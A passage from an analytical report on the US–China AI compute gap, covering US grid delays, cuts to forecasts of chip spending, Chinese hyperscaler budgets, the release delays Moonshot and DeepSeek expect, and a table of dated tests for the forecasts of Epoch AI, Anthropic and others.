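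**US power and construction.** Delays in the United States would reduce its advantage roughly in proportion. If delays kept a fifth of US compute from operating, a ratio of 11 to 1 would fall to about 9 to 1. The fifth is illustrative, because none of these forecasts estimates the size of the delays. China has fewer such problems, and its grid companies plan to invest more than $746 billion from 2026 to 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years. But filling the 20 gigawatts of Chinese data-centre projects with stated dates, at the efficiency of VNET's site, would take chips equivalent to around 10 million H100s, ten times Huawei's projected output for 2028.

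US demand could also weaken. SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of worldwide spending on AI chips by 28% for 2028 and 41% for 2029, according to the investment newsletter 456X Semi-AI (*SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*, 2026). If the 2028 cut meant 28% fewer chips for US companies and no change for China, a US-to-China ratio of 11 to 1 in new compute would fall to 8 to 1. The actual effect should be much smaller, because most of the cut comes from lower prices.

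**Chinese capital spending.** Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. If they kept up that pace and ByteDance spent the $70 billion it could spend, the four companies would spend about $150 billion a year, less than a quarter of what the four largest US hyperscalers planned for 2026. Doubling Chinese spending could halve the ratio of US to Chinese new compute if Chinese companies could buy chips freely, but under current controls much of the money would go into buildings or higher prices. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu also each spent more cash than they generated that quarter, so they may struggle to keep increasing their budgets.

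Of the five factors, licensing and rental matter most through 2028, because a government can change them within months and they involve more compute than Huawei is likely to make. Chinese memory could matter more by 2030.

### What Chinese developers expect

According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas compute would at least double the usual six months between its major releases. The model after Kimi K3 would then arrive in July 2027 or later, instead of around January.

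Kimi K4 may need much more compute than K3. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) describes plans for a significantly larger model. Moonshot has since cancelled a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026). The $150 million would have paid for about 2,400 B300 chips for a year at a recent rental price of $7.19 an hour each. Those chips could have pre-trained a model of K3's estimated size in about four months at DeepSeek-V3's efficiency.

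The News International reported that DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that their lag would grow from 3–6 months to 9 months if they lost all access to US models' answers, but it doesn't say how it learned of the estimate. That increase is consistent with Epoch AI's view that distillation, or training on another model's answers, reduces the compute needed several-fold.

These expectations suggest slower progress but not a collapse. They come from unnamed people, and Moonshot's applies only if the company loses all overseas access.

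### How to test the forecasts

| Forecast | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: Huawei under 4% of Nvidia in 2026 | Output below about 900,000 H100e | Output above 1.4 million H100e, or 6% | Spring 2027 |
| Moonshot: a year or more between major releases without overseas compute | No Kimi K4 before July 2027 | K4 in early 2027, although overseas access has ended | July 2027 |
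| DeepSeek researchers: 9-month lag without distillation | Lag of about 9 months on private tests | Lag still under 6 months, although distillation has stopped | End of 2027 |
| Epoch AI: Huawei's chips about four years behind | Ascend 970 roughly matches Nvidia's B200 from 2024 | Ascend 970 matches Nvidia's Rubin from 2026 | End of 2028 |
| Anthropic, scenario one | US lead of at least 12 months under tight controls | Shorter lead, although the controls worked | End of 2028 |
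| Anthropic, scenario two | Lag of a few months under loose controls | Lag of 12 months or more under loose controls | End of 2028 |
| Epoch AI: Huawei about 1% of Nvidia in 2028 | About 1 million H100e with Chinese HBM | More than 5% of Nvidia's output with Chinese HBM | Early 2029 |
| Everlyn and colleagues: overseas leases double | Almost 4 gigawatts leased | Leases at or below the 2026 level of about 2 gigawatts | End of 2029 |
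| Wu: 30% of world computing | 30% by the method that gave 21% in 2026 | A share near 21% or lower by that method | 2031, when data for 2030 should be available |

Several of these tests are conditional. For example, a share above 5% wouldn't refute Epoch AI's forecast if Huawei's 2028 chips contain smuggled memory, and investigators would have to take chips apart to check for it. Wu's forecast will be the hardest to score unless he or an official body publishes the method behind the 21%.
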